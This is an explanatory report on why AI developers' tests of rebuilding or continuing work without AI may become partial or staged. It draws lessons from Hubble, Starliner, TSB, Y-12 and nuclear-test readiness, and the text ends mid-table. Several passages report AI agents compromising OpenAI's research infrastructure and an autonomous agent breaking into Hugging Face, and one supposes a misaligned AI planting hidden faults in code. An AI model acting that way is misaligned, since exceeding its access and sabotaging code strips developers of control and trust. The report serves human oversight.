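# Why AI developers' tests of working without AI may become partial or staged

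## What is being tested, and why a drift is expected

A reconstitution test is an exercise in which staff at an AI developer must rebuild an AI system, or continue its development, without AI assistance. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now make new AI models largely with the help of existing ones. All three report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. People who stop doing a task by hand can lose the ability to do it, and the loss can go unnoticed while the tools keep working. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on replacing staff with AI, argues that organisations often discover the value of human capability only when something breaks. A test would let a developer discover a loss of skill sooner.

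No AI developer is known to have published such a test by December 2026. If developers do adopt these tests, the forecast is that organisers will tend over time to leave out the parts that staff are least likely to manage, or to arrange matters beforehand so that the team succeeds.

### Rebuilding and continuing

The test has two versions. In the rebuilding version, staff must produce a working model from materials that nobody has reason to suspect, such as an archived copy of the training code, data of known origin and machines with freshly installed software. In the continuation version, staff keep the current code, models and half-finished experiments, and lose only the AI assistance. They must repair what breaks, run the next experiment and keep the programme moving.

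These call for different knowledge. A few veterans might rebuild an older, simpler system largely from memory but be unable to find a fault in code that AI wrote last month. Success is also harder to define in the continuation version, because nobody knows how fast the work should go without AI. A tenfold slowdown could count as a pass or a failure, depending on the criteria the organisers set in advance.

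Both versions need a definition of "unaided". It clearly rules out chat assistants and coding agents. AI-built tools, meaning software that AI mainly wrote or maintains, are harder to classify. A team that runs its experiments through an AI-built scheduler is relying on AI's past work. That may be acceptable if the test is preparation for an outage, when the scheduler would still work, but not if it is preparation for discovering that AI has planted faults in the company's software.

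### When the ability would matter

A developer may have to work without a model after withdrawing it for misbehaviour. OpenAI took steps in this direction in the summer of 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the container service used for training (software that keeps each program in its own enclosed environment). It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for a different reason, preliminary evidence of dangerous hacking ability. In the training workloads it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but increased use of other model classes offset about 85% of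 the drop. Because work can move to another model in this way, the ability to work without AI matters most where the developer cannot trust the substitutes either, perhaps because they were built with the same data and training methods.

A developer might also lose confidence in its codebase. If an intruder or a misaligned AI has altered the code in ways that reviewers cannot find, the safe course is to discard it and start again from an older version. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, faced a limited form of this problem after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. According to the security-training organisation SANS, it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images (stored copies of a machine's software in a known good state) because it could not tell harmless leftover code from malicious code. But Hugging Face was restoring servers, and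 it had clean images to restore from. A frontier developer whose AI had been writing most of the code for a year might have to go back a long way to find an equally trustworthy copy, and it could not safely rely on the suspect AI to check the newer ones.

Another possibility is a long loss of service. Most outages are short enough for staff to wait out. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) describes one on 4 February that affected the company's Claude assistant and its coding tool for 35 minutes. On 12 June 2026, however, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all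 users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 did not return to general use until 1 July. A developer can therefore lose its best model for nearly three weeks without warning. But Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so the episode did not test how well staff could work without AI.

### How a frontier model is made

To build a frontier model, engineers first gather and clean very large quantities of text, code and other data. They write training code, which feeds the data to the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The large training run does this on thousands of specialised chips at once, typically for weeks or months. Engineers then train the model further to follow instructions and complete tasks, and evaluate what it can do and how it behaves. All of these stages depend on infrastructure, which includes the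 chips, networks, storage and the software that makes them work together.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring the large run as particularly tricky and reliant on rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. Such knowledge is hard to write down, and people probably keep it only by using it.

OpenAI describes how a single improvement reaches one of its core models. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the ideas that work into a core training run. A failure at any point can hold up the entire loop. In a reconstitution test, a team that can manage five components out of six may therefore end up with nothing usable.

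A test therefore needs a list of components that anyone can use to check what it covers. The research organisation Epoch AI provides a suitable list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US database of occupations and their tasks. The paper divides the work of a frontier developer into six phases and more than sixty tasks. OpenAI has since used the six phases to classify what its own coding agents do. The middle column below follows OpenAI's short definitions, and the right-hand column gives an invented example of unaided work in each phase.

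| Phase | What it covers | Example of unaided work |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Choose which of two training methods deserves a large run |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Plan an experiment that would separate two explanations of a result |
| Build | Code and datasets | Repair the training code after a hardware change |
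| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Notice that a large run is going wrong and bring it back to health |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Work out why a new model scores worse than the old one |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Write a handover from which another team can continue |

The everyday stages of model-making don't match these phases one to one. Data preparation and training code belong mostly to Build and the large run to Run, but evaluation includes parts of Build, Run and Analyze. Epoch AI considered sorting its tasks by stage of training but decided against it. This was partly because jobs such as writing experiment code recur at several stages, and partly because real training is far messier than the usual division into pre-training and post-training. A test whose stated scope is "pre-training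 and post-training" could miss a good deal of work without anyone deciding to exclude it.

The phases are broad. Epoch AI splits Run into monitoring runs, operating hardware and maintaining the service that answers users' requests. A test could cover only the last of these and still be labelled "Run". Large-scale monitoring may plausibly be the hardest part, since it is very expensive and relies on unwritten skill. At a company where AI writes nearly all the code, Build might be harder. Nobody can be sure which is hardest before a test, but the people planning it will usually have a fair idea of where their colleagues would struggle.

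### Full, partial, staged and skipped tests

Imagine a developer called Larkfield, which decides to test its staff once a year.

In a full test, Larkfield covers all six phases at working scale and under the conditions in which it would need to work without AI. It chooses sixty people at random, gives them no notice, turns off their AI assistants and has them rebuild the current model from an archived copy of the code. They work on the company's real cluster long enough to encounter the failures that usually occur in large runs.

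A partial test leaves out components or runs them at a much smaller scale. Larkfield might have the same sixty people write the training code and then try it on a model one thousandth of the usual size. This would provide real information about Build but very little about Run, because many faults in large clusters never appear in small ones.

In a staged test, Larkfield arranges the date, the scenario, the team or the answers to make success likely. It might announce the test three months ahead, pick the engineers who wrote the previous system by hand, and let them prepare notes on every known fault. Such a test can cover all six phases and still show almost nothing about how the rest of the staff would cope on an ordinary day.

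Larkfield skips its test because it falls in the same month as a product launch. Managers postpone it, and last year's pass stays on file.

A partial test is fine if it is clearly labelled as partial. It is cheaper, can be repeated more often, and may be the only sensible way to begin. The harm comes from false assurance, which is more confidence than a passed test justifies. If Larkfield's directors read "passed" and conclude that the company could recover from losing its AI, they are in a worse position than directors who know that nobody has checked.

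### The chain behind the forecast

Drift is a gradual change, over repeated tests, from full tests towards partial, staged or skipped ones. The forecast that it will happen at AI developers rests on a chain of five steps:

1. One component is both hard for unaided staff and costly to test.
2. Leaving it out is cheap, and hard for anyone outside the planning group to see. A report that lists what the team did looks complete to a reader who has no list of what it might have done.
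3. The team passes, since it did not attempt the part at which it would probably have failed.
4. Managers, and perhaps regulators or the public, read the pass as a sign of general readiness.
5. The organisers of the next test copy the plan of the last one, which worked, and the omission becomes the normal scope.

All of this can happen without anyone cheating. Each decision can look reasonable to the person who makes it, and the planner who drops the large run in the first year may intend to restore it in the second.

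In a simple model of the drift, let *p* be the chance, at each repetition, that organisers drop the hardest component from a test that includes it, and let *r* be the chance that they restore it once it has gone. If both stay constant, the share of tests without the component settles in the long run at *p*/(*p* + *r*). Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20% and *r* is 5%. Then 80% of tests eventually lack the hardest component, and a programme that began with a full test has about a 61% chance of lacking it after five repetitions. If *r* were as high as *p*, the long-run share would be only half. The forecast therefore depends on restoration being rarer than omission, and developers need not be especially keen to cut their tests. The fifth step gives a reason to expect restoration to be rarer, because a planner working from last year's document may never learn that the component was once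 there.

Tests could also become more complete over time. A careful developer might start with small exercises and add components as it learned to run them safely, so early partial tests would be steps toward a fuller one. The real disagreement is over the size of *r*, which depends on who sets the scope, what a full test costs and what happens to people who report a failure.

### What can count as evidence

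Indirect evidence supports reasonably well the claim that no such tests have been published. Bodkin and colleagues reviewed the existing assurance schemes for frontier AI and knew of none that allows development to continue only if there is evidence that the responsible staff understand what they are building. Checks of unaided understanding exist as proposals, including their own comprehension audit, an oral examination in which staff explain recent research to independent auditors without AI answering for them. Such an audit would test whether staff can explain a system, which is less demanding than rebuilding one.

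Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for following the automation of AI research, but none of them is a rebuild without AI. The closest would compare people working alone, people working with AI and AI working alone on the same research tasks. They caution that evaluations of this kind miss the unclear goals, long timescales and coordination between projects of real research, which are much of what would make a rebuild difficult. Outside AI development, a practitioner in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), an interview study of software engineering, wants AI-generated systems to remain diagnosable and reconstructable on demand. This idea is related, but the practitioner was describing a requirement, not an exercise anyone had carried out. Developers may have run tests privately, and a company has little reason to publish one that went badly.

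No one appears to have published the forecast itself, either. Epoch AI comes close with its warning about "streetlighting", the habit of extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure, but that warning is about predictions of AI progress. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher from a survey who makes a related complaint, that the more concrete a red line for automated AI research is, the less closely it is connected to the risk behind it.

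There is no series of tests to examine, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Observations at AI developers can show whether the pressures in the chain exist, for instance how far staff depend on AI-built tools and what a large run costs. Drills in other fields can show whether similar pressures have made tests partial or staged before, and under what conditions they didn't. Neither kind of evidence can supply a rate for AI developers, and any claim about what these companies will do remains a forecast. Comparing the plans of several successive tests at one developer would settle far more. It would be strong evidence against the forecast if the hardest component stayed in year after year, and evidence for it if that component was quietly dropped after the first test.

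## Tests in other fields that left out the hardest part

Official inquiries have examined several tests that omitted or softened the part most likely to go wrong. The inquiries usually record who narrowed the test, the reason they gave, and what managers believed after the team passed. The reasons vary, and there is good evidence of a compromised test in only one case, at a US nuclear site where guards saw the attack plans the day before a drill. Inspectors did not establish a motive.

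### A telescope too expensive to test whole

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and discovered within two months that it could not focus properly. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), the error in the main mirror's shape was ten times the permitted amount. The contractor, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the mirror by repeatedly comparing it with an optical template, but a lens in the device that produced the template was 1.3 millimetres out of position. The mirror matched the faulty template more closely than the contract required.

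An end-to-end test would have meant sending light through the assembled telescope and examining the image. NASA's investigating board estimated that a fully accurate test would have cost about as much as the optical assembly, partly because it could have required two more mirrors at least as large as the main one. Perkin-Elmer proposed relying instead on a single, carefully built template device, and NASA agreed. When the mirror passed the test with that device, both organisations treated its shape as proven.

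The price explains why nobody ran the full test, but a cheaper one was possible. People on the project believed a test had to be as accurate as the mirrors to be useful, but the board noted that a much rougher check could have caught an error this large. Late in the project, an advisory group had suggested simple checks of this kind. Managers did not seriously consider them, mainly because nobody was worried about a gross error, but also because of cost and schedule. Two other optical instruments had already shown the flaw during manufacture. Staff blamed the instruments, which they thought less reliable than the template device, and the colleagues who remained worried did not get their concerns heard outside their division.

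SEBoK's *Hubble Space Telescope*, a teaching case for systems engineers, lists the cost of an end-to-end test as $10 million and that of the eventual repair as $1 billion. The $10 million figure is hard to reconcile with the board's estimate for a full-accuracy test and would make more sense for a less accurate one. The board also acknowledged that it was judging the project in hindsight, and that the project had been over budget, late and under threat of cancellation.

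An AI developer could make the same mistake about accuracy. If it cannot afford to repeat a frontier training run, it may decide that a small rebuild would prove nothing and skip both. A small rebuild could still expose a gross failure, such as a team that cannot get the training code to run.

### A space mission tested in pieces

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. On its first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, the capsule's mission clock was off by 11 hours, so the capsule missed the engine burn that should have put it on course and never reached the station.

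Boeing had simulated the mission on the ground in separate pieces. The joint test with United Launch Alliance, the rocket's supplier, ended as soon as the simulated capsule separated from the rocket. John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, told reporters that continuing the test to the first engine burn would have exposed the fault, SpaceNews reported in 2020. A single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, according to Weitering (2020), in *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight*. The engineers thought it was more logical to test shorter stretches many times, and Boeing considered the result "adequate and comprehensive". Mulholland denied that the team had knowingly taken shortcuts. He had an interest in saying so, but his account is believable, because many short runs are easier to repeat and debug than one very long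 one.

The flight also exposed a software fault. The capsule's software had a map of thrusters and valves for the complete spacecraft but lacked the one it needed for the service module after it separated from the crew module. Engineers had tested the software on an emulator, a program that imitates hardware, because the real controller was in use for an engine-firing test. The emulator could not reveal the missing map. Boeing found the fault only while the capsule was in orbit and sent up a correction about three hours before landing. Without the correction, the two modules might have collided.

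In the first fault, each piece of the mission could pass its own test even though the clock carried a wrong value from one piece to the next. A reconstitution test that covered Build in spring and Run in autumn would have the same weakness, because nobody would have to run what the Build team had built.

The joint review by NASA and Boeing ended with 80 recommendations, including an end-to-end test before every flight with as much of the real flight hardware as possible, according to Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems*. Boeing agreed to run the long simulations and to repeat the uncrewed flight at its own expense. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) reports that NASA later classed the first crewed flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and that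 independent investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in qualification (the formal proof that parts work in the conditions they will meet) and cultural issues. Adding back the test that would have caught the earlier failure had left other gaps in the testing.

### A bank that protected its live services

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers from computer systems run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. SABIS, a subsidiary of TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, had built the platform to run in two data centres at once. Many customers immediately had trouble reaching their accounts. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB did not return to normal operation until December. It received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress.

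Around the end of February, less than two months before the move, TSB had cut back a test of how its online and mobile banking would perform with both data centres working together. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the bank's regulators, found that the decision bypassed the committee that should have made it. TSB treated the decision as purely technical and considered the risk that the test would disrupt services already in use, but not the risk of leaving it out. The regulator thought the test would probably have revealed a configuration fault that later kept customers out of online and mobile banking.

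TSB had moved some services, including cash machines, to the new platform early, which is normally a good way to reduce the risk of a single large switch. But the bank had no separate environment for performance tests. The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the migration for TSB's board, found that one of the data centres was reserved for live services, Tech Monitor reports. SABIS had recommended testing only one data centre to avoid interrupting the cash machines, according to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*. The early moves had therefore given the bank a respectable reason to test less.

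The bank was also working to a deadline, though the regulator does not say that the deadline caused this particular cut. In September 2017 TSB's directors asked for a new plan because the old one was failing. Nine days later, before the new plan existed, the bank publicly announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018. Test phases that should have run in sequence ran in parallel or changed in scope, and testing ended only the day before the decision to go ahead. Tech Monitor reports that when internet banking failed to carry the target load, the bank lowered the target.

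TSB (2019) defends its directors by arguing that the evidence they had indicated readiness. They had nine successful dress rehearsals and transition events, a pilot involving more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers. The directors also rejected parts of the law firm's account. Their defence is partly fair, but little of that evidence could have revealed a mismatch between two data centres under full load, and the many successful tests obscured the lack of one that could.

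TSB had also rehearsed for a crisis, but its exercises involved only senior executives and assumed that they would resolve any incident within a few days. Its written guides covered the first 48 hours. Many of the real problems took weeks to resolve. An AI developer could misjudge its ability to work without AI in the same way, because a team may cope for three days on what it remembers and has already prepared.

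Years later, regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. They later fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to manage and supervise the outsourcing adequately.

### Guards who had seen the attack plans

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes nuclear weapon parts and stores enriched uranium. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for nuclear weapons. Y-12's guards practise against mock attackers. These live exercises cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so staff simulate most attacks on a computer and check selected results in the field, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004).

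On 26 June 2003 the guards faced four mock attacks in a test meant to supply realistic data for the site's security plan. Simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and began an inquiry, which found that two participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did, but the inspectors judged the results tainted and unreliable.

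They heard conflicting accounts of who had authorised the viewing and published no finding about motive. The guards' employer, the contractor Wackenhut, had an incentive to get a good result, because its fee depended partly on its performance. It also had an opportunity to influence the result, because its staff helped to plan the exercises in which their colleagues were tested. These facts don't prove that it did so.

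Several current and former guards told inspectors about a much longer pattern, going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had replaced scheduled guards with better prepared ones, kept extra armed staff on standby and revealed targets in advance. They also said guards had disabled the laser equipment that registers a simulated hit by putting mud or tape over the sensors. The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it. The two employees whom witnesses named denied passing on controlled information, and suggested that colleagues had mistaken ordinary training on the site's weak points for leaks. That is a reasonable objection to some of the stories, but it does not explain the covered sensors.

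To deal with the standby guards, Wackenhut had by then changed how exercises began. Organisers recorded where everyone was at a chosen moment and started the exercise from those positions. But tests could still leak in other ways. In 2012, after intruders had breached the site, the department sent inspectors to test the guards' knowledge. Officials emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It eventually reached shift captains and their subordinates, who used it as a "training aid", according to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*. The document was headed "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". Supervisors said they had not noticed the heading, but the Inspector General did not find this credible, Oak Ridge Today reports. Officials had to postpone and rewrite the test, and the company later lost its contract at Y-12.

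The four victories in 2003 aroused suspicion because simulations had forecast two defeats. Without that forecast, the victories would have looked like good news. No comparable forecast exists for a team rebuilding an AI system by hand, so a staged success would be harder to recognise.

### An ability that nobody could exercise

US readiness to resume nuclear testing is the closest parallel to the problem of reconstitution. Until 1992 the United States checked its weapons by exploding nuclear devices under the Nevada desert. It then stopped, but a presidential directive required NNSA to stay able to conduct such a test within two to three years of an order. Staff had to preserve a skill without using it, though their predecessors had practised it routinely.

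National policy ruled out the hardest part, so planners at the site could not have restored it. The contractor's staff instead trained by attending classes, reading, and taking part in other experiments, including subcritical ones, in which explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A 1999 audit found that the contractor's key staff had maintained their skills.

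Three years later, auditors were much less confident. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration’s Test Readiness Program* (2002) reports that the Nevada organisations had lost nearly half of their test-experienced staff in five years, and almost half of those remaining could retire within another five. Existing staff could not fill at least 36 of 209 key positions. Some trained employees told the auditors that training did not adequately replace experience of real tests. A scheme to bring back retired specialists had no record of what many of them could still do.

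The equipment had decayed in a similar way. The manufacturer no longer supported one imaging instrument, and nobody at the site could repair it. Programmers expected to have to rewrite hundreds of programs for newer operating systems.

The site used a computer simulation to check that it could still meet the deadline, instead of exercising every part of a test. The simulation modelled the way staff had worked in 1992. Since then, safety rules had ended practices such as working 48 hours without a break, so the same jobs would need more people or more time. NNSA told the auditors that the simulation was no substitute for any technical or logistical work and was not a critical capability. The auditors replied that the contractor had used it to demonstrate readiness.

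In response, NNSA pointed out that much of the technical skill was at the weapons laboratories, which the audit had not covered, and that other experiments kept modern instruments available. It also argued that buying equipment without knowing what kind of test the president might order would be expensive and add little. The auditors accepted that the laboratories mattered, but noted that Nevada and its support organisations supplied more than half of the key staff.

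The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of Test Readiness at the Nevada Test Site* (2009) describes further decline. Site training had shrunk to tabletop exercises (discussions of what people would do) and lunchtime seminars. Existing staff could not fill 34 of the critical positions, which now numbered 183. That share, 19%, was close to the 17% of 2002, but about a quarter of the people the contractor counted as qualified had never taken part in a nuclear test. The contractor also expected the remaining safety work to take nearly four years, longer than the period allowed for preparing a test. Site managers remained confident they could meet the deadline by using newer equipment and people from other experiments.

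Money explains some of this. From 2004 to 2009 NNSA spent an average of $15.7 million a year on readiness, against an estimated need of $17.5 million. A congressional committee, which thought testing was diplomatically and politically impossible, had praised the agency for requesting no dedicated funds. The auditors therefore made no recommendations. Letting a skill lapse can be reasonable if the people in charge admit they are doing it, but here the official requirement stayed in force while the means of meeting it shrank.

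Steeves (2020) concluded in *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* that it was uncertain how quickly the United States could resume nuclear testing. The question became urgent in October 2025, when President Trump called for an immediate return to testing. The arms control analyst Hans Kristensen estimated that a simple explosion would take six to ten months, a fully instrumented test 24 to 36 months, and a test to develop a new warhead about 60 months, according to The War Zone's *Experts Explain How Reviving Nuclear Weapons Tests Would Actually Happen*. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, said that a quick explosion was feasible if the government only wanted a "stunt" and did not care about the data, The Independent reports. A country can therefore be ready to set off a bomb without being ready to learn anything from it. A reconstitution test can cause the same confusion about readiness if a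 team can produce a model but not one good enough to use.

In December 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025) was still quoting NNSA's statement that it maintained readiness to conduct an underground test. NNSA continues to run other experiments at the Nevada site. On 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives underground there, but NNSA (2026) says the purpose was to help detect small nuclear explosions elsewhere. Such work may keep some crews in practice, but it is not evidence that the country could carry out a nuclear test on time.

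### A company that kept breaking its own service

Netflix is a counterexample because its tests grew harder over time in a competitive business. Izrailevsky and Tseitlin's *The Netflix Simian Army* (2011) describes Chaos Monkey, a program the company built to switch off randomly chosen servers while customers were using the service. It ran during working hours, with engineers standing by, so if any software depended on one particular server, the weakness was likely to show up on an ordinary weekday.

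Netflix went on to rehearse larger failures. One tool simulated the loss of an "availability zone", a group of data centres that Amazon rents out, and another, Chaos Kong, simulated the loss of a whole Amazon region. On 20 September 2015, a fault at Amazon disrupted its main region on the US east coast for several hours. In *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015), Netflix's engineers report that their service was disrupted only briefly, which they credit to having practised moving customers to other regions.

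Several things kept the risk of these tests low. Netflix rented large numbers of interchangeable servers, so losing one did almost no harm. Engineers could end an exercise that went badly and send customers back to the original machines. Servers also fail on their own, so the company would have faced many of these faults anyway, at less convenient times. Because the tests were frequent, engineers designed new software to survive them, which made later tests less dangerous.

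These exercises mostly checked whether software could recover, but Google's annual disaster tests checked people as well. Krishnan, who helped to run them, writes in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) that organisers broke live systems and deliberately prevented key experts and leaders from helping, rather than picking the best team. The tests occupied hundreds of staff for several days and sometimes caused real outages and lost revenue. Google accepted this partly because the right people were already on hand to contain the damage, and partly because it treated failures as faults to fix rather than reasons to reprimand staff.

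Both accounts come from employees who were proud of their programmes, so they are better evidence that such tests are possible than that they always went well. They also describe failures that a company can recover from in minutes or hours. A developer can't return a months-long training run to normal so easily, and has no large stock of idle frontier clusters on which to try one.

### How far the cases carry over

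The pressures in these cases match those on an AI developer to different degrees.

| Case | What was missing | Pressure behind it | Counterpart in a reconstitution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble | End-to-end optical test | Price of a full-accuracy test | The large training run |
| Starliner | One continuous simulated mission | Length of the run | Work that passes from one phase to the next |
| TSB | Load test across both data centres | Danger to live services, on a late project | Tests on machines that customers or researchers are using |
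| Y-12 | Surprise | Motive unknown; the contractor had a stake in the result | A team that knows the faults in advance |
| Nuclear testing | The explosion itself | National policy, then a limited budget | Substitute exercises while experienced staff leave |

None of these cases closely matches reliance on AI-built tools. The closest is the Nevada instrument that nobody on site could repair. But people had designed that instrument, and others could in principle have studied the design, whereas AI-built tools might contain code that no one has ever understood.

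The cases also provide almost no evidence of how often projects leave out their hardest test. We know about them because something failed or an auditor found a problem. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 projects omit their hardest test, and 10 of those fail badly enough to cause an inquiry. The other 900 test in full, and 9 of them fail as badly. Ten of the 19 inquiries would then find an omitted test, even though 90% of the projects had tested in full. The cases here were also chosen only from inquiries that had found such an omission. The nuclear audits are a partial exception because no nuclear test had gone wrong before the auditors arrived, but they too may attract attention because they found a problem.

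Leaving a component out of one test is different from drift, in which tests become less complete as they are repeated. Hubble, Starliner and TSB each involved preparation for a single launch or migration, so they show how a component comes to be left out, but not whether it stays out of later tests. The evidence of drift comes from Nevada, where training dwindled between audits, and from undocumented testimony at Y-12. Netflix's tests became more complete over time. The inquiries contain good examples of organisers dropping the hardest component, but very few of anyone restoring it.

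Boeing is the clearest example of an organization restoring the part its tests had left out, and it did so after a public failure. Starliner's clock error appeared shortly after the capsule left its rocket, TSB's faults within hours, and Hubble's within two months. By contrast, an AI developer that passed a partial reconstitution test might not have to work without AI for years, just as the United States went decades without a nuclear test. During that time, no failure would reveal what the test had missed.

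## Reliance on AI-built tools

A reconstitution test can lose its hardest component, even if nobody removes anything from the plan, if the organisers define "unaided" so that staff may keep using tools that AI built. How much AI help this definition allows depends on how much of the work AI has already taken over. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on that share in 2026.

### What staff now leave to AI

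According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

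In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also tries to measure how much of its research and development as a whole AI performs, using a scale devised by Epoch AI. Claude "led" about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the result. Anthropic also relied on AI to produce the figures, which are based on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation.

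OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of agent running time each) for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human one. The count includes agents that other agents start, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, and many agents run at the same time, so the figure doesn't mean that AI does the work of three extra people. Staff also still steer the agents a good deal. They intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. Many of OpenAI's researchers now get much less practice at carrying out tasks themselves, though they are presumably still in practice at deciding what to do.

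AI has also taken over much of the repair work, and this may matter more to a reconstitution test than the volume of code. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes agents resolving infrastructure problems that once required specialist support.

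OpenAI gives no attendance figures and calls part of this evidence anecdotal. The change could be harmless if agents answer the routine questions and leave the difficult ones to specialists. But a specialist who hears fewer questions also sees fewer faults, and a researcher who always asks an agent may never learn which colleague understands the storage system.

At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days. By that estimate, staff could still have solved the problem without Claude, but an unaided team that meets several such faults in a month would quickly fall behind.

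Staff also depend on AI to explain their own systems to them. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Of those surveyed, 42% used Claude every day to understand existing code. Interviewees said they now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues, and one said that junior people came for help less often. Another said they did not know Git or Linux, two of the most basic software tools, very well and relied on Claude to make up for it. However, respondents estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done, such as building convenient dashboards. A team rebuilding a model could do without most of that work.

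The dependence seems to have grown since then. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague said staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read another's output. These are two people's remarks, and neither company has published figures on how many of its staff could explain the code they are responsible for.

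Finally, AI checks the work of other AI. A reviewer based on Claude reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they go in. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Other AI systems monitor what Anthropic's agents do. IT之家 reports that they flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination and pass about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, to people.

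If Anthropic switched off its agents for a test, there would be no new transcripts to check. But code that AI had already written and approved would still be in use, and staff might have to repair it without having read it before.

### How closely people read the code

Public figures on code review come from open-source projects, where anyone can see the comments. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written changes, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for changes without it. Both figures exclude accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk.

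Much of this fall may come from the growing volume of code. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, or about 2.8 times as much. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before across 2.8 times as much code, the rate per line would drop to about 35% of its earlier level. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups of changes, but it suggests that people may be reading about as much code as before while the amount they don't read grows.

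Formal approval held up better than comments did. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes made with AI, though this gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. It fell below 30% for the bulk accounts. A company that recorded only whether someone had approved each change could therefore miss most of the decline in comments.

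Open-source contributors may work quite differently from staff at a frontier developer. Comments are also a crude sign of understanding, because a reviewer can read clear code carefully and have nothing to add.

### What "unaided" rules out

The organiser of a test without AI can choose stricter or looser rules. Each rule in the table includes the ones above it.

| Rule | What staff lose | What they must do instead |
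|---|---|---|
| No chat assistant | Quick answers and short pieces of code | Search manuals and ask colleagues |
| No coding agent | Software that writes, runs and repairs code by itself | Write and debug by hand, and watch training runs themselves |
| No AI-written documentation | Manuals, code comments and incident notes | Work out how the system behaves from the code, or from people who remember |
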